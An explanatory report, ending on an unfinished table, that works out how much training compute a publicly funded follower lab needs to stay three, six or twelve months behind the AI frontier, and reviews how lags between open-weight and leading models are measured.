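# How much compute it takes to stay a fixed number of months behind the AI frontier

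## What it means to follow the frontier at a fixed distance

At any moment a handful of companies have the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the level those models have reached is the frontier. Other developers, the followers, use much less computing power to build models that can do roughly what the leaders' models could do some months earlier. In 2025 Anthropic, one of the leaders, spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the growth of AI. Some followers hope to overtake the leaders, but a follower can also aim to stay a fixed distance behind, such as three, six or twelve months, for as long as its funding lasts.

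Suppose a publicly funded laboratory has chosen to stay six months behind the frontier. Its funders will ask what that costs this year and what it will cost in three years. The second question is much harder to answer, because the leaders use more compute every year, while better methods and cheaper chips make any given result less expensive to reproduce. It isn't obvious in advance whether these trends together will raise or lower the lab's bill.

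In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle powers to fund a shared model "one or two steps behind the frontier". The model would be insurance in case someone rations access to the best models, and a competitor that stops any single supplier from locking in its customers. They think a frontier model is probably beyond such a coalition and a slightly older one is probably affordable, but they support this with national totals for AI investment, not with a cost for the model itself.

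### Compute, efficiency and the frontier

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer works through examples and adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce the model's mistakes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, by 2025.

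A round figure for one frontier run is 10^27 FLOP. An H800, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, but it can't sustain that rate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the first and largest stage of training achieves between 15% and 35% of the maximum. At 30%, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 107,000 of these chips for a year. Newer chips would reduce that number.

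More compute gives better models because it lets a developer train a larger model on more data. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and how well it performs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that each further improvement usually takes a larger addition of compute than the last. This is one reason people in the field think in multiples, so a growth rate of 5 means five times as much every year. Compute is not enough by itself. Pilz and colleagues add that large training runs are difficult to engineer and need talented researchers, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Meta and xAI struggle to keep up with the leaders despite almost unlimited resources.

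An efficiency gain is any change in method that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, whether through a better algorithm or better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute, where a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. After the shift, the old capability takes less compute, and the old amount of compute produces a higher capability. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect, and their main point is that both happen together. The same discovery that lets a small developer reproduce last year's best model usually lets a large developer build a better one.

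A recent change in training methods shows how large an efficiency gain can be. Developers train a model in two stages: pre-training, in which it learns from an enormous and varied body of data, and post-training, which refines it for use. Around September 2024 the first reasoning models appeared, whose post-training teaches them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that a developer could then spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training to match the performance of a model with about $200 million of pre-training. That is close to a tenfold saving on the run, but the total cost of developing the model may not have fallen, because the experiments behind such a run had become more expensive.

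A lab's final training run uses much less compute than its research and development as a whole. The final training run consists of the pre-training and post-training that produce the released model. Epoch AI excludes "derisking runs", the trials a company uses to find out beforehand what will work. Total research and development compute also includes those trials, the generation of artificial training data, basic research, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs. They estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Newspaper figures for the cost of training a model usually cover only the final run, so a public lab that used one in a grant application would ask for a fraction of what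 it needs.

"Frontier" can mean the runs with the most compute or the models that perform best, and those aren't always the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* uses the first meaning when it tracks the training compute of the top five models. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Bengio and colleagues note, but it outperforms the older model on a range of tests. Conversely, Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a lot of compute for what they can do. A lag in months is the time from when any frontier model first reached some level of capability to when the follower's model reaches it. The calculation uses frontier compute as the best available guide to how much compute it first took to reach that level.

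### A fixed capability and a fixed lag

Reports that AI is becoming cheaper to train are common, and most are correct. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reports reaching a slightly higher score than GPT-2 for about $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 every year for seven years. Cheaper chips and better methods both contributed to these falls.

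The falling compute requirements in these cases don't imply that staying six months behind the frontier also takes less compute over time, because each case involved reproducing a fixed target, such as GPT-2. The six-month-old model to match changes every month, and each new one has generally taken more compute to make than the one before it.

Imagine two labs. Lab A wants to match today's frontier model, which took 10^27 FLOP to train, and doesn't mind when. Lab B wants to always be exactly one year behind the frontier (a year gives rounder numbers than six months). Suppose that the frontier's training compute grows fivefold every year, that the compute needed to reach any capability falls tenfold every year once someone has reached it, and that both labs can use the better methods as soon as they exist. The table shows how many FLOP each lab's final training run would need if the lab trained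 in each year.

| Year | Frontier run | Lab A: match the frontier model of year 0 | Lab B: stay one year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

The compute Lab A needs falls by a factor of ten each year. Lab B needs a tenth of the compute that was used to train the previous year's frontier model, because of one year of efficiency gains. In year 2, for example, Lab B has to match the frontier model of year 1, which took 5 × 10^27 FLOP when it was new and takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later.

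In year 1 the two labs need the same run, because the year-old model is then the one Lab A has been waiting for, but by year 3 Lab B needs 2,500 times as much compute as Lab A. The match in year 1 is probably why people confuse the two targets. They correctly work out how much compute it would take to reproduce a particular recent model, then treat that amount as what it takes to stay a year behind, as if it would hold steady or even fall in later years.

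Pilz and colleagues describe the same situation without numbers. In their example, only the largest investor in compute can reach some capability X at first. A moderately funded developer reaches it later, and an individual later still. By then the largest investor can do things the others cannot, and it will have advanced further if it has also raised its spending, as the large companies did. A lab that holds its compute constant gets better models every year but can still fall further behind.

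The right target depends on what the lab is for. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and better ones have added little since. Pilz and colleagues give content filters as another example, since a fairly weak language model may already catch most of the harmful phrases. A public body with such a task should behave like Lab A, because waiting will save it a great deal of money. A lab that exists as insurance against losing access to the best models can't follow Lab A. Its country stands to lose more as the frontier advances, and a model that was one year behind when the lab opened would be four years behind three years later.

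The table lists compute in operations, not dollars. A dollar buys more operations each year, so Lab B's budget can grow more slowly than its compute. The table alone doesn't show whether the budget has to grow at all.

### The five inputs

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to performance into two steps. A lab first buys operations, getting more per dollar as chips improve, and then turns them into performance, getting more from each operation as methods improve. Keeping the steps separate prevents the common mistake of treating a fall in dollar cost, such as Karpathy's, as a pure efficiency gain and then subtracting the falling price of chips a second time. The calculation for a lab like B needs the five inputs below. The first three give the size of its final training run, and the other two convert that into a yearly cost.

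- **Lag (L)** is the time, in years, between the frontier first reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it, so that six months is L = 0.5.
- **Frontier growth rate (g)** is the factor by which the training compute of frontier models grows in a year, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 since 2020.
- **Catch-up efficiency rate (c)** is the factor by which the compute needed to reach an already reached capability falls in a year, and it is by far the least certain of the five, with Epoch AI's essay offering a best guess of 10 and a likely range from 2 to 50.
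- **Price-performance rate (h)** is the factor by which the computation that one dollar buys grows in a year, about 1.5 for AI chips since 2023.
- **R&D multiplier (m)** is a lab's spending on all research and development compute divided by its spending on final training runs, which on Denain and Wu's figures was about 10 for OpenAI in 2024.

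## The formula for three, six and twelve months

The first three inputs determine the size of a follower's final training run. C(t) is the training compute of the frontier model at date t, and the follower wants to finish a model today that matches the frontier of L years ago.

Frontier runs grow by a factor of g each year, so the run of L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of g^L:

C(t − L) = C(t) · g^(−L)

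At Epoch AI's figure of g = 5, frontier compute doubles about every five months. If today's frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, the one six months ago took 10^27 divided by the square root of 5, or about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same step appears in an economic model of a lab that delays its own progress for the sake of safety, by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Compute there grows fourfold a year. A lab that starts a year late can retrace the path it would have taken with one eighth of its compute, where an immediate start would have used half. Gan's late lab learns nothing from anyone else, so the saving comes only from the growth of compute. A real follower also has the benefit of the cheaper methods that people have found since the frontier model appeared. Over L years these reduce the compute needed for the old capability by a factor of c^L:

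follower's run = C(t − L) · c^(−L)

If c is 3, half a year of better methods divides the requirement by the square root of 3, and the run of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP becomes one of 2.6 × 10^26. Dividing the follower's run by today's frontier run, C(t), gives the compute share:

compute share = (g · c)^(−L)

For Lab B, which stayed one year behind with g = 5 and c = 10, the formula gives a share of 1/50. This matches year 0, when the lab needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP against the frontier's 10^27. The date no longer appears in the formula, so the share is the same every year, although the lab's run grows with the frontier. Because the formula uses only the product of the two rates, overestimating either one by half leads a lab to plan for the same run, which is too small.

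### The shares

Published estimates of c range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for the years 2023 to 2025, and contrasts this with the rate of about 3 that Ho and others had measured for pre-training alone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation.) Taking 3 as a slow rate and 16 as a fast one, with g = 5, gives these shares of the frontier's current training compute:

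| Catch-up efficiency | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain (c = 1) | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| Slow (c = 3) | 51% | 26% | 6.7% |
| Fast (c = 16) | 33% | 11% | 1.3% |

Epoch AI's best guess of 10 falls between the slow and fast rates, and gives 38%, 14% and 2% of the frontier run's compute at three, six and twelve months. If the frontier run uses 10^27 FLOP, a lab six months behind would need 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the slow rate and 1.1 × 10^26 at the fast one. A lab twelve months behind would need 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow rate and about 1.3 × 10^25 at the fast one.

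Efficiency gains save the smallest share of compute at short lags because they have had little time to build up. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 over twelve months, 4 over six months and 2 over three months. If it improves 3-fold a year, three months of progress saves about a quarter of the compute. At that slower rate, most of what a lab gains by waiting three months comes from the leaders moving to larger runs.

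This also means that an error in c matters less for a lab with a short lag. A three-month lag takes much more compute than a twelve-month lag, but the amount is easier to predict. Across the published range of c, from 3 to 60, the compute needed for a twelve-month lag varies by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of about 2 for a three-month lag.

### When the methods arrive late

All these shares assume that the follower can use each improvement as soon as it exists, but the leaders have good reason to prevent this. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. They think methods now spread mainly when researchers change employers, and partly through leaks and independent rediscovery.

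Rediscovery can be fairly quick. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Several labs also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. But Epoch AI adds that even a lab that instantly knew how a new model worked would have to train its own, and suggests this could plausibly take three months.

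In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that inside access is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This only loosely supports a knowledge delay of three months, because Buck was asking what helps with safety work and considers secret algorithms the least important part of that. Some secrets also last much longer. Buck notes that OpenAI kept o1 to itself for about ten months.

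Let d be the knowledge delay in years. The follower then benefits from better methods only during the part of the lag that remains after the delay:

compute share = g^(−L) · c^(−max(0, L − d))

The term max(0, L − d) equals L − d when the lag is longer than the delay, and zero otherwise. With d = 0.25, or three months, the shares rise as follows:

| Lag | c = 3, no delay | c = 3, delay of 3 months | c = 16, no delay | c = 16, delay of 3 months |
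|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 6 months | 26% | 34% | 11% | 22% |
| 12 months | 6.7% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

At three months, the lab needs 67% of the frontier's compute whatever the efficiency rate c is. If its training run also lasts three months, the lab has to start training on the day the frontier model comes out, before it can learn much from that model. A public funder should think of such a lab as more or less a competitor at the frontier.

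For lags of three months or more, the delay multiplies the required compute by c^d, which is about 1.3 at the slow rate and 2 at the fast one. The same delay therefore adds more compute when methods improve quickly. A lab that counts on a high c to keep its budget down has the most to gain from hiring people who know the current methods.

The formula underestimates the compute a follower needs when its delay in learning new methods is longer than its lag behind the frontier. It assumes that the follower can match the frontier model with no more compute than the original developer used. But a lab that learns of new methods six months late and wants to be three months behind has to train with older methods than those used in the model it wants to match. If methods improve threefold a year, it needs about 88% of today's frontier compute, not the 67% the formula gives.

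### The lag that a given run buys

A public lab may know how much compute it can get before it has chosen a lag. Taking logarithms of the version without a delay and solving for L gives the answer in years:

L = ln(1/share) / ln(g · c)

Suppose the lab has enough compute for a final run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the frontier run takes 10^27, a share of 5%, or one twentieth. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. The logarithm of g · c is 2.7 if c is 3, which puts the lab about 13 months behind, and 4.4 if c is 16, which puts it about 8 months behind.

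If the follower learns of new methods d months late, and d is shorter than the resulting lag, the delay adds d · ln(c) / ln(g · c) months to the lag. A three-month delay adds 1.2 months at the slow rate and 1.9 months at the fast one. It adds less than three months because older models took less compute to train, which makes them easier to match whether or not the follower knows the latest methods.

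Shortening the lag by one month multiplies the required compute by the twelfth root of g · c. That is an increase of 25% at the slow rate, where g · c is 15, and 44% at the fast rate, where it is 80. To be five months behind instead of six, the lab would have to enlarge its run from 2.6 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the slow rate, or from 1.1 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26 at the fast one. Doubling the run's compute shortens the lag by about three months at the slow rate and about two at the fast one.

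Each month closer to the frontier raises the required compute by the same percentage, so the increase in FLOP gets larger as the lag shrinks. At the slow rate, going from twelve months behind to eleven takes an extra 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Going from four months to three takes an extra 10^26 FLOP, about six times as much, so a funder who asks for "three or four months" leaves a very large amount of compute unspecified.

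Small errors in measuring the lag matter for the same reason. If a lab believes a model is six months behind when it is really eight, a true six-month lag takes 57% more compute than the lab thinks at the slow rate, and about twice as much at the fast rate.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats g and c as smooth exponentials, but GPT-5's run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, and the tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning techniques came in one step. Suppose one such saving arrived every year and there were no others. Half the time, a lab six months behind would be able to use a saving that its target model didn't have, and would need 4.5% of the frontier's compute. The rest of the time it would need 45%. The smooth formula with c = 10 gives 14%, which is wrong in both cases. The error is smaller for longer lags, because they contain more steps.

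Some gains also can't continue indefinitely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from 2026, points out that engineers can keep raising the fraction of a chip's capacity that a training run uses, but never beyond 100%. Today's share depends only on what g and c were over the past L years, so it still holds, but it may not stay the same over the next decade. If g fell to 3 while c stayed at 3, a lab six months behind would need 33% of the frontier's compute instead of 26%, although the frontier run would be smaller than on the old trend.

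Another assumption is that capability depends only on compute and on methods that everyone shares. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express a model's capability in this way:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). This factor is the catch-up efficiency rate, c. Their central estimate of c is about 6. They also warn that better methods may change k as well as b, in which case c would differ between large and small training runs. A follower with 1% of the frontier's compute trains at a much smaller scale than the leaders, so some new methods may reduce its compute needs by a smaller factor.

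Developers don't all get the same result from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the very best models, which is good evidence for a formula based on compute. But the main developers' models still differed widely after the researchers allowed for compute, release date and developer. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

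For comparison, moving from a twelve-month lag to a three-month lag takes about 8 times as much compute at the slow rate and 27 times as much at the fast one. A badly designed run could therefore more than cancel out the extra compute a lab bought to shorten its lag. The factor of 41 probably exaggerates the danger for a competent general-purpose lab, since it comes from a single test and may partly reflect models that specialise in other things. But a lab that gets half as much out of each operation as the formula assumes would fall about three months further behind at the slow rate, or two at the fast one. Pilz and colleagues add that high-quality data could become concentrated at one developer, and extra compute might not make up for that.

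The version without a delay also assumes that c applies from the first day, but there is little evidence on whether it does. MIRI's estimate comes from trend lines through models released over more than two years, so it can't show what happens in the first three months after a new capability appears. The knowledge delay suggests a slow start, but distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could make the start fast. A follower can begin distilling as soon as it has access to the frontier model, and it can use the outputs in the last stage of a training run already under way.

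Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the compute needed severalfold, though it calls the evidence patchy and notes that leaders could withhold their best models. An immediate threefold saving would lower the share for a three-month lag from 67% to 22%. If the first model to reach some level wasted a lot of compute, as Epoch AI suspects Grok 3 did, a careful follower can beat its efficiency at once, but the follower may have to wait for a new idea if that model was already very efficient.

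### Counting the same gain twice

The frontier efficiency rate, a, is the factor by which better methods multiply the value of the leaders' compute each year. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If the leaders' training compute grows 5-fold a year (g = 5) and a = 3, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

A lab one year behind needs 1/15, or 6.7%, of the frontier's effective compute. The factor of 15 already includes a year of better methods, so dividing by c as well, because the lab has better methods than the leaders had a year ago, would count that improvement twice. If c is 3, this mistake gives 1/45, or 2.2%, and a lab that planned on that share would end up about 17 months behind instead of 12.

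In the equation from Ho and colleagues, a rise in b both makes the leaders' next model more capable and reduces the compute needed to reproduce last year's capability, so a and c are equal. In practice, estimates of the two can differ, partly because c also includes techniques such as distillation that mostly help followers. The follower's formula uses only c. If a lab takes its value of c from data that include distilled models, it shouldn't subtract a further saving for distillation, because c already includes it.

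Double counting between efficiency and hardware can be harder to spot than in Karpathy's dollar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that buys more chips, but connecting them lowers their utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. This is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who assumed the new chips would run at 60% has already counted it. In another example, new chips can calculate with less precise numbers, and engineers adapt the training method so that this does little harm. The resulting 1.3-fold saving could be counted as better methods or as better hardware. In a follower's budget, both gains belong in the price of compute, not in c.

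## Measuring how many months behind a model is

The usual way to measure how far a model is behind the frontier is to choose a measure of capability, find the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two models' release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to open-weight models, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. Most published lags are for such models. Outsiders can run them and compare them with the leaders' closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners.

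Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337 on it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi was 64 days behind when it was released. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

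The 64 days correspond to L in the formula. The 93 days are the age of the best capability the follower could offer on 3 December, which grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. If a lab releases one model a year and each is six months behind on its release, the lab is eighteen months behind just before it releases the next one.

The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The lag is 52 days if measured to the unveiling and 64 days if measured to the promised weights release.

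### Months and points

The gap can also be measured in points. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap in points is useful to customers because it measures how much better the leading model is today. Planners can use the gap in months to see how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level.

The two can move very differently. On another Artificial Analysis score, the Intelligence Index, Willison reported 55 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its launch and 58 for the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. In early December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points. Kimi was the same model, but the leaders had released better ones. (Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in this index from time to time, which may account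 for some of the increase.)

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Converting a gap in ECI points into months requires knowing how fast the frontier gains points, which is not simple to determine. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose from 154.2 to 159.4 points, or about 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months rather than four.

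Jumps in the frontier can explain the difference. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored slightly less, 150.0, in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The procedure counts from Gemini 3 Pro, so it gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of five months. But if the frontier had risen in a straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it would have passed 151.6 in late September, almost seven months before Kimi K2.6 came out. The gap in points fits this longer lag, since Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later, and 7.8 points is about six and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

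The frontier's rate of progress also changes. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so by 11 November the frontier had gained 8 points in about ten weeks. A lab required to stay within 8 points of the frontier would have had to cut its lag from about four months to ten weeks, which takes 1.5 times as much compute at the slow rate of efficiency gains (g · c = 15) and 1.8 times as much at the fast one (g · c = 80).

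Some measures make the conversion easier. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. A funder can picture this gap more easily than 8 points on an index.

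### What the measurements found

Government institutes also measure the gap. In the United States this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were held out, meaning that the tasks are not public. CAISI then combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

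probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from all the results together and converts θ to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. The closest match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

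Two months later, CAISI tested a newer Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on cyberattack tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the ECI to assess the newer GLM-5.3. Both models that CAISI tested also appear in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which applies Raschka's procedure to the Intelligence Index.

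| Date | Measured by | Measure | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight models | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, two held out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
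| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models | 4.4 |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 6 |

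The most recent evaluation involving CAISI does not estimate a lag in months. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated attack against a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

It's unclear whether the lag is shrinking. On the ECI it grew from three months to four, but on cyberattack tasks AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) splits the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous era. They took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to catch up with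 Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current era.

A public lab shouldn't budget on the assumption that such a trend will continue. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lags on the Intelligence Index and predicted, half in jest, that the gap would reach zero around 3 December, but Raschka's figure for that day is 93 days.

### Why the measurements disagree

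DeepSeek V4 Pro is 2.2 months behind in one row of the table and 8 months behind in another, and most of that difference probably comes from the choice of tests. A developer can train a model for a public benchmark, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

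CAISI found the same pattern within a single model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen and reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. In CAISI's own tests, it came within four percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the models, since GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on them. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

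Daily use also suggests that public benchmarks make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. They attribute this partly to better products built around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks, since developers can train models on similar tasks.

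Private tests can make open models look worse than they are. People who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's true overall lag could therefore be somewhat less than eight months, but two months is hard to believe.

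The lag also seems to depend on the kind of task. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on reasoning from photographs about IKEA furniture assembly. A lab that exists to protect a country's networks should care more about the cyber figures than about a general index.

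Some of the disagreement comes from how much compute testers allow a model while it answers. A reasoning model usually does better if it can write more intermediate steps. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 on the ECI when it answered directly and 142.4 when allowed about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning. At 14 points a year, that is a difference of almost four months for the same model. CAISI and AISI apply the same per-task token limit to every model. Comparisons that use each developer's preferred settings may partly measure differences in how much compute the models use per answer.

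Finally, uneven release dates can make a tiny difference in score look like a large difference in time. A model that scored 150.0 on the ECI in April 2026 would have matched GPT-5 and been more than eight months behind. At 150.1, it would have been compared with Gemini 3 Pro instead and been five months behind. No index is precise enough to distinguish those two scores. Epoch AI's 95% range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so on its score alone the model could have been more than eight months behind or level with the frontier. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the ranges for other models are skewed in the same direction and some of the error may cancel out in comparisons.

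### Models the leaders have not released

All these lags start from the day a frontier model became available to the public, although its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They treat Anthropic's Mythos as the model behind Claude Fable 5 and assume that its training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. AISI was already describing a jump in the cyber abilities of a preview version of Mythos in April, which gives outsiders some direct evidence of such a delay.

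The lag between the dates on which two developers finished training is:

lag in training = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5. If Fable 5 was ready 114 days before its own release, Ergo came out 289 days, or nine and a half months, after Anthropic had a model of that level. Amazon must also have taken some time to release Ergo after training it. If that took 60 days, the two models would have finished training 229 days apart.

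If we use release dates, C(t) means the compute of the best model on the market. The formula still works as long as the leaders' delay in releasing models stays roughly constant. But if the leaders began holding models back for an extra three months, a follower's measured lag would shrink by up to three months without any improvement in its own models.

A funder might prefer a lab that is six months behind the best existing model, released or not, especially if the lab is meant as insurance against a leader that keeps its best model to itself. With a delay of 114 days, the lab would have to release its model a little over two months after the leader releases its own. It would need 2.3 times as much compute at the slow rate and 3.9 times as much at the fast one. The lab also couldn't show that it had met the target, because nobody outside the leading companies can test unreleased models or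 knows when their training ended.

### The lag a public lab should promise

A promise to stay "four months behind" can require quite different compute budgets, depending on how the gap is measured. Going by the ECI figures, good open-weight developers already seem to achieve four months, but on CAISI's tests one of the best of them was eight months behind. The table shows how much compute each target takes when the frontier run uses 10^27 FLOP and the follower gets new methods immediately.

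| Target | Slow rate (g · c = 15) | Fast rate (g · c = 80) |
|---|---|---|
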